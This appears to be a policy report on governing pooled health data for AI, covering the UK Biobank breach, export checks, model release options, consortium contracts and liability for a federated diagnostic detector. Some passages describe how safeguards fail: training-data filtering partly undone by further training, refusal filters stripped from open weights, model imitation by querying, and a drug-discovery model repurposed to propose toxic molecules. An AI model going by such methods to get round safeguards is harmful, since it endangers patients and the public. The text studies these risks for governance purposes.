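From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download volunteers' records under a contract. It opened a cloud platform to all researchers in 2021 and made it the normal way to access the data in mid-2024. The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers could still export their own results, and nobody checked that a file labelled as results contained only results. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings modified tables of records and exported them as results.

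UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked export checks. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' data off the platform until the checks were in place, and it was already buying an automated system for them.

After the incident, UK Biobank first planned to strictly limit the size of exported files, with daily monitoring, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). A size limit would stop someone from taking whole genomes, but not diagnoses. A table with ten one-digit answers for each of 500,000 people is about 10 megabytes, the size of a few phone photographs. UK Biobank then decided to keep the platform closed until it could check what data leaves it.

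UK Biobank estimated that checking by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 360 of the 28,582 researchers it wrote to in April. Staff would have to check trained models too, because the inquiry saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on volunteers' records to reproduce those records. A steward should treat a model as a copy of the data until memorisation tests show otherwise.

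### What the inquiries have found

The board's inquiry found that UK Biobank's monitoring had missed every listing, so UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off. The chief executive learned of the problem on 15 April and the full board on 21 April. Emails to volunteers started on 28 April and the last letters went out on 7 May, by which time many had heard from the media. That delay angered volunteers more than anything else. The nine recommendations include telling a board committee within 24 hours, being able to contact every volunteer on the same day, and setting up a dedicated security team.

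The inquiry was internal. Its chair also heads UK Biobank's audit committee and its secretary is the organisation's general counsel, although it did appoint an independent risk expert. It acknowledged that it relied heavily on what the Chinese hospitals told it, which it had little means of checking.

Before the 2024 change, about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data. The most troubling finding is that about 700 of them, whose agreements have ended, have not confirmed that they deleted it. Closing the platform does not affect those copies. Researchers have also published records by accident, usually by posting their analysis code on a public site with the data attached. UK Biobank can audit an institution's computers under its contract, but as Rocher points out, no audit can recover a file that is already online.

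The Information Commissioner received UK Biobank's report on 17 April and sent questions, which UK Biobank had answered by 5 May. On 29 April the regulator's criminal investigators made a separate enquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence. The regulator does not appear to have published findings from either enquiry.

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP: phased data access from September* (2026), Rory Collins, the chief executive, set out a slower plan, with no downloads at first, manual checks later in the year and automated checks by early 2027. Institutions that have not met their training, reporting and deletion duties will remain without access, which gives the 700 a strong reason to reply. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that the bodies supplying health records must approve, and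 that controls will also cover uploads from untrusted sources.

The platform had not reopened by the end of September. According to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had cleared the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for official approval. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces a 16 December briefing for researchers on the "staged reopening", so the reopening seems close or already under way.

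### Has approval based on trust failed?

UK Biobank vetted researchers and their institutions, had them sign a contract and then largely relied on them to keep it. Critics argue that this was never enough. *Trust without safeguards*, an article from BMJ Group, calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services because others have an independent reviewer check results before release. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, from the campaign group medConfidential, criticises how the board's report describes the Five Safes, a British framework for research access. The report describes "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications, whereas the official definition requires screening outputs before release.

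The incident only partly supports the critics. At two of the hospitals, the person who took the data had never been vetted and used the account of someone who had. Stricter vetting would not have stopped them, and multi-factor login is little help when a colleague shares access. Checking exports would probably have caught a table with a row for every volunteer. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly concludes that oversight must continue after approval, through logs, controlled release of results and the power to suspend users.

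Tighter access hinders research. Researchers have published more than 18,000 papers using UK Biobank, and the closure interrupted analyses and threatened thesis deadlines. John Danesh of Cambridge University, who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, warns that restriction delays discoveries and that few people ever see this harm. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, says her field's work would stop without an exemption, because developing a model on the images can take months even on specialised chips and isn't feasible on the platform. Both have an interest in access, as would anyone with first-hand knowledge of these problems.

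Few volunteers withdrew, despite the headlines. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. An earlier story about access by researchers in China had led to 166 withdrawals. These figures don't show how many people will now refuse to join the next study.

Rocher prefers systems such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data and don't handle the records. This suits statistics on coded records but is much less suited to Thomas's work, because people who develop ways of analysing scans have to look at scans. A steward could exempt a named project on a named computer, and inspect that computer during the project as well as at the end.

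The strongest case is for checking exports and building the checks before opening the platform. Most of the disruption in 2026 came from having to add them afterwards. The checks also have to be quick. Inoue cautions that slow, awkward rules push researchers towards making local copies and transferring files informally, which the rules are meant to prevent.

A British government minister has also promised new guidance on controlling research data (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026), and in July the Department of Health and Social Care set out expectations for how approved users get access to human genetic data (*Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, 2026).

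### Purposes that the rules forbid

Export checks won't stop a user from misusing data without exporting it. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed in 2024 claiming to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank compares researchers' publications and patents with their approved projects and asks for an explanation if they don't match. This comparison misses anyone who never publishes, such as a company that keeps its results private and uses them to set prices.

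The European Health Data Space makes some purposes illegal for everyone who gets data through it. Article 54 of the regulation forbids using the data for:

- decisions that harm a person or group because of their health data, if the effects are legal, social, economic or similarly significant;
- decisions about job offers, or worse terms for goods and services, including refusing insurance or credit and raising premiums;
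- advertising and marketing;
- developing harmful products, such as illegal drugs, tobacco, weapons or products designed to be addictive;
- anything that conflicts with ethical rules in national law.

A health data access body can revoke a user's permit, bar the user from the scheme for up to five years, and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. While the user works in the secure environment, the access body can read the logs and compare the work with the permit.

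Enforcement gets much harder once a model is released. Suppose the sepsis company trains its model under a permit, passes the release checks and sells copies. An insurer buys one, runs it on its own customers' test results and charges those with high scores more. The ban covers data obtained through a permit, so it probably doesn't apply to the insurer, which never held a permit or accessed the pool's records. Other laws on data protection, insurance and discrimination might apply.

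The access body can still act against the sepsis company only if the company itself broke a rule. The access body has the most power before release, so it should set its terms then. As a condition of the permit, it could require that every licence repeat the forbidden uses, that buyers pass the same terms on, and that the company keep a list of buyers. A national insurance regulator could then ask insurers which models they use and check the answers against that list. These measures don't work for a model that anyone can download anonymously, or for an insurer in a country with no interest in enforcing European terms.

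A company has better evidence of how its model is used if it hosts the model and customers send in cases. It can easily tell an insurer that submits records for 200,000 healthy people in one night from a hospital that submits records for 40 feverish patients a day. But an insurer might still avoid detection by giving a false purpose and sending its policyholders' records in small batches.

### When a useful model has a harmful use

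Some models can be misused because of the abilities they were built to have, even if everyone who built them followed the rules. Drug companies pool toxicity results so that a model can warn chemists away from harmful compounds, but a model that does this reliably could also help someone find them. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* how a small drug-discovery company tested this risk with its own software. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The team made none of them, and anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would still have to make it and handle it without being caught.

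Pathogen data raises the same problem. Measurements of how changes in a virus affect its behaviour help researchers design vaccines and spot worrying variants early, but they could also help someone make a more dangerous virus.

Pooling adds to the risk because it brings together results, few of which are public. MELLODDY's gains were markedly larger for safety tests, which provide the kind of knowledge that is easiest to misuse. The same gains could keep dangerous drugs out of clinical trials, and for most toxicity data that benefit is far more likely than someone using the data to poison people.

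AI's capabilities in biology are also changing quickly. In March 2025, the US National Academies judged that existing tools could not design a new virus from scratch. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working virus genomes designed by AI. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, but a risk assessment from early 2025 is already out of date.

### Grading biological data by risk

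*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes sorting biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modeled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Most data would stay open. Controls would tighten for a narrow class of data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous to people, and only approved researchers could use the most sensitive data, in secure environments.

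The case for grading depends partly on whether withholding data really keeps a model from gaining an ability. The developers of Evo 2, a large model of genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model did poorly on them, as intended. Black and colleagues (2025) then trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model regained some ability, including on a virus not among the 110, although it scored only about 0.6 on that test, where guessing would score 0.5.

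In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a text model's training data. This barely reduced the model's general abilities, and it remained weak on the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on such material. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering doesn't replace controls on the finished model.

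Withholding data from training therefore makes misuse harder without ruling it out, and it probably works better for private data pools than these experiments suggest. The virus sequences left out of Evo 2's training are in public databases, so anyone with enough skill can train the model on them. An outsider can't do that with a drug company's unpublished results.

There are serious objections to grading datasets by sensitivity. Vaccine designers and attackers can use the same measurements, so any restriction slows some defensive work. Researchers in poorer countries, which often supply the samples, may find it hardest to get approval. The rules would hardly hinder a well-funded state, which can produce its own data. Datasets are also hard to classify, because a result that looks harmless today may become sensitive when better models arrive.

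A steward can limit what members give up to prevent misuse by testing how much the sensitive data improves the model. It trains one version with the data and one without, then compares them on the task the members care about. If the score falls from 0.82 to 0.81 without the data, the members lose little by releasing that version. If it falls to 0.70, they should keep the data and restrict the model. In a federated pool, nobody can see all the records to grade their sensitivity, so each holder has to grade its own under the same written rules, and the steward should ask to see borderline cases.

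### Four ways to release a finished model

| Option | What people outside the pool get | What the steward can do if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members only | Nothing | Ask known members to delete their copies |
| Hosted access | Answers to the cases they send in | Block a user, correct the model or switch it off |
| Vetted users | A copy to run and adapt | Penalise a named user, who may still have the copy |
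| Open weights | A copy that anyone can keep and change | Publish a warning |

Restricting a model to members of the data pool protects trade secrets and suits a toxicity model built by rival drug companies, but few outsiders can then test it. If a hospital pool did this, patients at hospitals that could not afford to join would also go without a useful tool.

Hosted access gives the steward the most control, since the steward can log every request and withdraw the model in minutes. But hospitals must send patients' data to the host, which federated training let them avoid. A determined user can also ask enough questions to train an imitation of the model on its answers, so the host should limit the number of requests and look for unusual patterns.

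Vetted release of a model suits a hospital that needs to adapt it to its own patients. It has the same weakness as UK Biobank's downloads, because once a copy leaves, the steward depends on the recipient's honesty and on nobody else using the recipient's account. Marking each copy differently, as with the patient codes, may help trace a leak but won't reverse it.

Open weights let anyone examine the model, test it on neglected groups of patients and use it without a contract. But nobody can recall the copies if a patient withdraws or researchers discover that the model can reproduce records. Filters that block harmful requests offer little protection, because people who have the weights can often remove the filters.

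The steward can release a model's weights after a period of hosted access, but it cannot recall them once they are released, so starting with hosted access is more cautious when in doubt. The sepsis model has few parameters and no obvious use as a weapon. The hospitals might host it for a year while they test what it reveals about patients and check its results at hospitals outside the pool. They might then publish it, though they should expect an insurer to download it.

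## Dividing ownership, costs and liability among contributors

The members have to agree on who owns the model, who pays for it and who compensates anyone it injures, whether they host it, license it or publish it. They should sign these terms before training starts, because afterwards each member will know how much it gained and will bargain accordingly.

### The clauses a pool needs

| Clause | What the members should settle |
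|---|---|
| Joining | Who may join, and who votes on new members |
| Minimum contribution | How much data each member must bring, and of what quality |
| Ownership | Who owns the model's parameters (its *weights*), including later versions |
| Outsiders | Whether non-members can buy a copy, buy predictions or get nothing |
| Exit | What a departing member keeps, and what the pool keeps of its contribution |
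| Audit | Who may inspect a member's labels and logs, and with how much notice |
| Warranties | Which facts about its data each member promises are true |
| Indemnities | Which losses one member must repay to another, and up to what limit |

Several law firms have published advice on these clauses, and it tends to favour their usual clients. Kennedys' *Training AI on health data* recommends listing the permitted uses, because a regulator may reject a catch-all permission. It also advises agreeing who owns any version of the model that someone trains further. In the sepsis pool, for example, the liver centre might adapt the shared model to its own patients, and the other hospitals might want to use that version.

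The American law firm Foley & Lardner warns health AI companies that many contracts don't cover what happens when the contract ends. It wants companies to settle whether they may keep using the data, whether they keep their rights to the trained model, and whether they must return or destroy anything. American hospitals sign a separate privacy contract with any company that handles patient records. If the commercial contract lets the company de-identify records and the privacy contract forbids it, the privacy contract usually prevails.

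Hospitals' lawyers worry more about giving away value. In *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, Metnick and Rozier-Byrd urge hospitals to agree at the outset who owns the data and any datasets derived from it. They add that a joint venture with a for-profit company can endanger a hospital's tax-exempt status, a risk hospitals often overlook.

In a warranty on its labels, a hospital can honestly promise that it followed the agreed labelling procedure and told the steward about every fault it knew of, but not that every diagnosis is correct, because doctors make mistakes.

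Voting also causes friction. One person Kuo and colleagues interviewed described an "inner circle" of experienced members who lead and an outer circle content to follow. That can work well until the two circles disagree, so the contract should list the decisions that need everyone's consent, such as selling the model.

### Two ways to own a shared model

In the AI Structural Biology network, the drug companies that train a model together jointly own its weights, and only those companies receive the model, according to the terms that Apheris publishes. The contracts distinguish what each company contributed from what the companies produced together. Each company also decides which computations may run on its data, while Apheris arranges the contracts and approvals.

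The drug company Eli Lilly is the sole owner of TuneLab, which it launched in September 2025. Lilly trained models on its own research data, which it estimates cost more than $1 billion to obtain, and lets selected biotechnology companies use the models. In return, those companies contribute training data through a federated system that a third party hosts, so Lilly doesn't see their records directly.

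A small company with a few hundred compounds probably gets a better deal from TuneLab than it would as a founding member of a consortium, which might not admit it. But Lilly controls the models and could change the terms, and a company that relied on the models would have little power to object. Lilly may also compete with its partners or want to buy them.

Countries differ on whether one co-owner can license a shared invention or work without the others' consent, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. The members should therefore write out what each may do with the weights, rather than just agree that they own them jointly.

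### Free-riding and the value of a contribution

A *free-rider* takes the shared model while contributing little to it. A company might hold back its best data, or a hospital might make a few random changes to the model it received, send it back and claim to have trained it.

The simplest defence is to require a minimum contribution, but a minimum number of records would exclude the hospitals with rare cases that the pool most needs. Requiring contributors to label their data properly and pass an audit is fairer, because a small hospital can do both.

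Some pools may want to measure what each member adds and pay accordingly. The best-known method is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. A member's Shapley value is the average amount that member adds across every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose that hospital A's data alone would produce a model worth €4 million and hospital B's a model worth €2 million, while their combined data would produce one worth €10 million:

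| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B, then A | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

Hospital A's share is €6 million and hospital B's is €4 million, which add up to the total. Each hospital gets what its data was worth alone plus half of the €4 million that cooperation created. If both use the model and each gains €5 million from it, B would pay A €1 million to reach those shares.

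Other rules do worse here. Paying each hospital what the pool would lose without it would give 8 to A and 6 to B, a total of 14, which is more than the model is worth. If A has 4,000 records and B has 1,000, dividing the value by records gives B only 2, so B gains nothing by joining.

Calculating the Shapley value requires training a model for every combination of members. That means 31 models for five members and 1,023 for ten, which is impractical when each takes weeks to train. The result also depends on the test cases. The liver centre would earn almost nothing on a test set with few liver patients, however useful its records were to those patients.

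Members can also cheat by enrolling a copy of their data under a second name. Suppose A's and B's data are largely interchangeable, so that each is worth 8 alone and together they are worth 10. The formula gives each member 5. If B enrols a copy of its data as a second member, A's share falls to 4 and B collects 6 in total.

Methods that need less computation compare each member's model update with the others'. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) tested 12 ways of combining updates in simulated markets where members were paid if their updates were selected. The methods tended to reject honest members with unusual data and pay attackers who had made their updates look alike. The harm grew over repeated rounds as underpaid honest members left. It was also worse when honest members added noise to protect privacy, because the methods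 treated the noise as contamination.

Nobody yet runs such a market at scale. According to Song and colleagues, existing consortia share costs under a flat agreement, which suits similar members but works less well as they become less alike. Paying members by contribution would also require someone to see each member's update, which competing companies use encryption to prevent.

For most hospital pools, a flat fee adjusted for size, a quality requirement and equal access to the model are probably good enough. The steward can retrain the model once a year, leaving out one member's data at a time, to help spot free-riders, but shouldn't base fees or payments on the results.

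### Pooling between rivals

Competition law also limits pools of drug companies or banks, though it may never affect a pool of hospitals. European and American law both forbid agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can be enough to break these rules.

Prices, planned launches and production capacity should therefore stay out of the pool. Federated training helps, but its results can also reveal secrets. If the shared model suddenly performs very well on one family of proteins, members may guess that a rival is working on that family. The steward should show each company its own detailed scores and only totals for everyone else. A model that recommends prices is even riskier, because rivals who follow the same recommendations may stop competing even if they never share any records.

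Refusing access to a pool can also break the law. In 2022 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Insurance Ireland, a trade association whose claims database helps insurers to detect fraud. The Commission was concerned that the association had made it harder for outsiders to compete by arbitrarily delaying or refusing access. Published, objective entry conditions become more important as a pool becomes more essential to an industry.

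European competition law automatically exempts joint research between rivals if their combined market share is no more than 25% and all of them have full access to the results. They can charge each other for that access, but not so much that the price becomes a barrier. It is therefore safer for a pool to charge a member that contributed little than to refuse it the model. Groups with a larger market share can still cooperate lawfully, but they have to justify the agreement themselves. American members need advice on the particular case, especially since December 2024, when the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

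### Why airlines report their own mistakes

A hospital that finds it has supplied wrong labels has a reason to stay quiet if admitting it means being expelled and charged. Aviation had the same problem with pilots. Its pools of safety data depend on people reporting errors that nobody else saw, so the rules protect those who report.

Under the US Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report mistakes to a committee that normally includes the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the employees' union. The committee looks for a remedy, and the FAA generally doesn't punish people whose reports the committee accepts. Crimes, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety get no protection. A similar rule limits the FAA's use of flight data that airlines collect under approved monitoring programmes. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs another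 reporting system and removes names before sharing what it learns.

Protection for contributors who report a fault should also depend on their fixing it. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on dozens of aircraft, but it kept flying them. An FAA supervisor allowed this, and the agency did not propose a penalty until the following year, when it sought $10.2 million.

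A data pool could adopt a similar rule. A member that promptly reports a labelling error, stops using the affected records and helps to correct them would keep its membership and owe the others nothing for retraining. A member that hid the error would lose both protections. The rule can apply only between members, because they cannot waive an injured patient's claim.

### One injury

Suppose five hospitals, A to E, use federated learning to train a detector for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A steward coordinates the training, and a company sells the detector as a medical device from March 2028. Hospital D took its labels from the night doctors' provisional reports instead of the corrected final ones, so about 300 scans with small clots went into training labelled as clear.

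At a sixth hospital, the detector marks a patient's scan as clear. The radiologist agrees after a quick look, and the patient goes home. Two days later she collapses and is left with permanent heart damage. Her losses come to €300,000.

### The company that sold the detector

Her strongest claim in Europe is against the company, under the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a retrained detector can count as a new product if the retraining changes its risks enough.

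The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI and programs that run in the cloud. Under the directive, the patient has to prove that the detector was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that the company was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A missed clot doesn't prove a defect by itself, because no detector finds every clot. Her lawyers would look for a pattern, such as the detector missing far more small clots than the company's documents suggest. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, which helps her case.

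Several rules make the proof easier:

- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the detector broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to log how they operate, and a missing log could count.
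- If the case is too technically complex for her to prove the defect or the causal link, she needs to show only that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works.

The company can challenge each presumption. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would probably fail, because the test is what the most advanced knowledge allowed, not what the company knew, and an ordinary audit comparing labels with final reports would have found D's mistake.

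The company also can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming hospital D or the radiologist, or limit its liability to her by contract. But a contract may limit how much a hospital can recover from the company. Foley & Lardner notes that many software contracts cap liability at the previous 12 months' fees, and suggests higher caps for clinical uses. If the sixth hospital pays €20,000 a year, a 12-month cap might leave it €280,000 short when it tries to recover from the company €300,000 it has paid out.

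Causation may be her hardest problem. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that when software only prompts a human decision, national law still governs questions of alternative causes. The company will argue that the radiologist would have missed the clot anyway.

### The hospital that supplied the wrong labels

The patient can use the directive against hospital D only if the hospital's data was a component of the detector. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product, and the patient could claim the full €300,000 from either.

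The definition of a component looks wide enough to include training data. It covers any item, "whether tangible or intangible", or raw material integrated into a product. Training data is intangible, the detector could not exist without it, and people often call it AI's raw material.

But the directive's introductory text states that information is not a product, and neither are digital files as such. The European Law Institute concludes that data as such isn't a product, though a continuous supply of data that a product needs to work can count as a related service, and so as a component. The directive's example is live traffic data for a navigation system. D's scans are different because the company's software doesn't use them after training.

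The better reading is that a dataset handed over once for training is not a component, but no EU court has ruled on this. A hospital that sends live blood results to a detector that can't work without them is in a much weaker position.

Federated training makes the argument harder for hospitals. D sent back model updates instead of scans, and an update is a set of changes to the software itself. A lawyer could argue that an update is more like a software component than a file of records is. D would reply that its changes were averaged with those of other contributors and that it never supplied a component commercially. It would be odd if a hospital increased its liability by keeping records on its own systems, but hospitals should ask their insurers about it.

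Other legal systems may answer differently. *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) argues that definitions in India's consumer law could classify data providers as "manufacturers".

If the directive doesn't cover D, the patient can still sue D for negligence under national law. She would have to show that D owed a duty to someone it never treated, that using provisional reports was careless, and that this caused her injury. D's liability to the company is simpler because it depends on their contract. If D promised to use final reports, it broke a warranty.

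*ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that European law requires companies providing high-risk AI to have contracts with the suppliers of its components, tools and services. It is unclear whether a hospital that supplies training data counts as such a supplier, so the company should sign a contract with every contributor.

### The steward and the treating hospital

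If the steward only coordinated the rounds, the patient would have to prove it was negligent, for instance by skipping the label audit it had promised. If it developed the detector or put its name on it as the maker, it counts as a manufacturer. A small non-profit steward may not realise that putting its logo on the product can make it one.

The directive does not cover a pool that publishes an open-source model free of charge and outside any commercial activity. A company that then builds the model into a product is liable for its defects. Publication is therefore attractive to the pool's members, but a hospital that downloads the model directly has nobody to sue under the directive.

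The sixth hospital used the detector but didn't make it. The European Law Institute discusses a similar example, in which an AI system misses a cancer. The Institute treats the AI as a product when judging its developer, but treats the hospital's interpretation of the output as a service, which the directive doesn't cover. A patient at the sixth hospital would therefore have to rely on national medical law for a claim against it. Her lawyers would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the clot, and whether the hospital had tested the detector on its own patients.

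If the sixth hospital had built the detector for its own use, it could also be liable as the manufacturer. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2001 over a defective fluid that a Danish hospital had made to flush a donated kidney. The European Law Institute thinks the same reasoning could extend to software, but the court would have to confirm it.

### Compensation for misused data

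Suppose instead that the detector reveals the diagnosis of one of D's own patients. The directive doesn't compensate for loss of privacy, but the GDPR lets people claim for both financial loss and distress. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a claimant must show actual damage, however minor.

If the five hospitals and the steward designed the project together, they are probably *joint controllers*, the GDPR's term for organisations that share responsibility. They must make available to patients the essence of how they have divided their duties. However those duties are divided, D's patient can claim full compensation from any controller involved in the unlawful processing, unless that controller proves it was in no way responsible for the damage. A controller that pays in full can then recover the others' shares.

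Hospital B could have to pay for a leak that began on the steward's server. An indemnity between the members can require the steward to reimburse the hospital, but the hospital will recover only what the steward can pay.

### The law Europe withdrew, and the American position

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people with negligence claims. Claimants could have obtained documents about high-risk systems, including specifications of the input data, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the harm if the claimant proved that the defendant broke a relevant rule, that this probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output led to the damage.

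The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). The withdrawal has little effect on the patient's claim against the company, because the product rules are stronger anyway. It does more harm to her claims against hospital D, the steward and the sixth hospital, because there she has to prove fault under ordinary national rules.

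The proposal may return. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's answer is a weak one for the patient, because the AI Act is meant to prevent harm and doesn't set rules for compensating victims. In the same month, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, about the difficulty of dividing responsibility among everyone who contributes to an AI system.

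In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The legal summaries that judges consult define a product as something tangible, but according to the European Law Institute, courts no longer rule out treating software as one. A Los Angeles jury recently found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms. Most such lawsuits concern social media and chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to how courts would treat medical devices. Bills in Congress would add federal rules, but none had passed when the Institute published its analysis in June 2026.

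An American patient would probably sue the radiologist and the hospital for malpractice and the company for a defective product. If the detector had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, federal law would block many claims about its design. Most devices take a lighter route that gives the company much less protection from these claims. But American lawyers can demand documents from people and organizations they aren't suing, such as hospital D. The EU directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to the case and leave disclosure by anyone else to national law.

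### When nobody can prove whose labels were wrong

That difference matters most for a federated pool, because D's scans and labels never left D. The directive lets the patient ask for evidence at the company's disposal, so the company can hand over everything it has without revealing the mistake. The court then has no refusal to penalise.

If D still has the exact records it trained on, an expert can test their effect. Because training involves chance, the expert would train the detector ten times with all five hospitals' data and ten times without D's. If the detector misses the patient's clot in seven of the runs with D's data and one of the runs without it, roughly six of the seven misses are due to D's data, which would persuade many judges that D's labels were a likely cause. Ten runs of each version is few, so the expert should do more if the members can afford it.

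If D has deleted its records and encryption hid the individual updates, nobody can run the test. The log would record only that five authorised contributions arrived. Even if everyone accepts that one of the five hospitals supplied bad labels, the probability that it was any particular one is 20%, so a court that requires a probability above 50% would find against none of them.

American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that harmed their daughters many years later. The daughters often couldn't identify the manufacturer, so in 1980 California's highest court allowed them to recover damages from the companies in proportion to each company's market share. Courts might hesitate to do the same with hospitals, because the manufacturers had all sold the same dangerous drug, while four of these five hospitals did nothing wrong.

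The patient can still win against the company, since she doesn't need to know which hospital was at fault. The company pays €300,000 and has nobody to recover it from. It will then either raise its price or refuse to build products on federated models.

The members can agree in advance how to divide an untraceable loss. An equal split, at €60,000 each, would charge careful and careless hospitals the same. A better rule would require each member to keep a sealed copy of the records it trained on, except those of patients who withdraw, for as long as the detector is in use. A member that couldn't produce its copy would bear a larger share, so that a hospital that deleted the evidence wouldn't be better off than one that kept it.

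### Strict liability, insurance or a shared fund

| | What the patient must prove | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the manufacturer | Defect, damage and causal link | The company | Useless if the company is bankrupt |
| Liability insurance | Whatever the claim against the insured party requires | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The policy may exclude the loss |
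| Shared fund | Only that the detector contributed to the injury, if the rules say so | Users or members, through a levy | Careful members pay for careless ones |

Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless. This helps the patient, because she has one obvious defendant, and the pool, because the company can demand better labels from every member. It may discourage companies from using pooled data whose labels they can't inspect, but a company that can't get any assurance about the labels probably shouldn't be selling the detector.

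Insurance makes a promise to pay credible. The EU already requires makers of medical devices to have enough financial cover for their potential liability. Insurers can demand label audits before covering a pool, though they have few past claims on which to base premiums. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance in its first evaluation of the Product Liability Directive, due by December 2030.

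A shared fund is the only one of the three that can compensate a patient injured by a detector that met the expected standard of safety. If hospitals use the detector on 200,000 scans a year and it contributes to two injuries averaging €300,000 each, a levy of €3 per scan would cover the compensation. The United States has funded compensation for vaccine injuries in a similar way since the 1980s, with a tax on each dose. The directive also lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when no one is liable or the liable parties are insolvent.

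The best arrangement for a health pool is probably to make the company liable to the patient first, require it to carry insurance, and keep a small fund for cases where it can't pay or nobody can trace the fault. The fund should recover its money from any member that hid an error, because members would have no reason to check labels if the fund always paid regardless of the cause.
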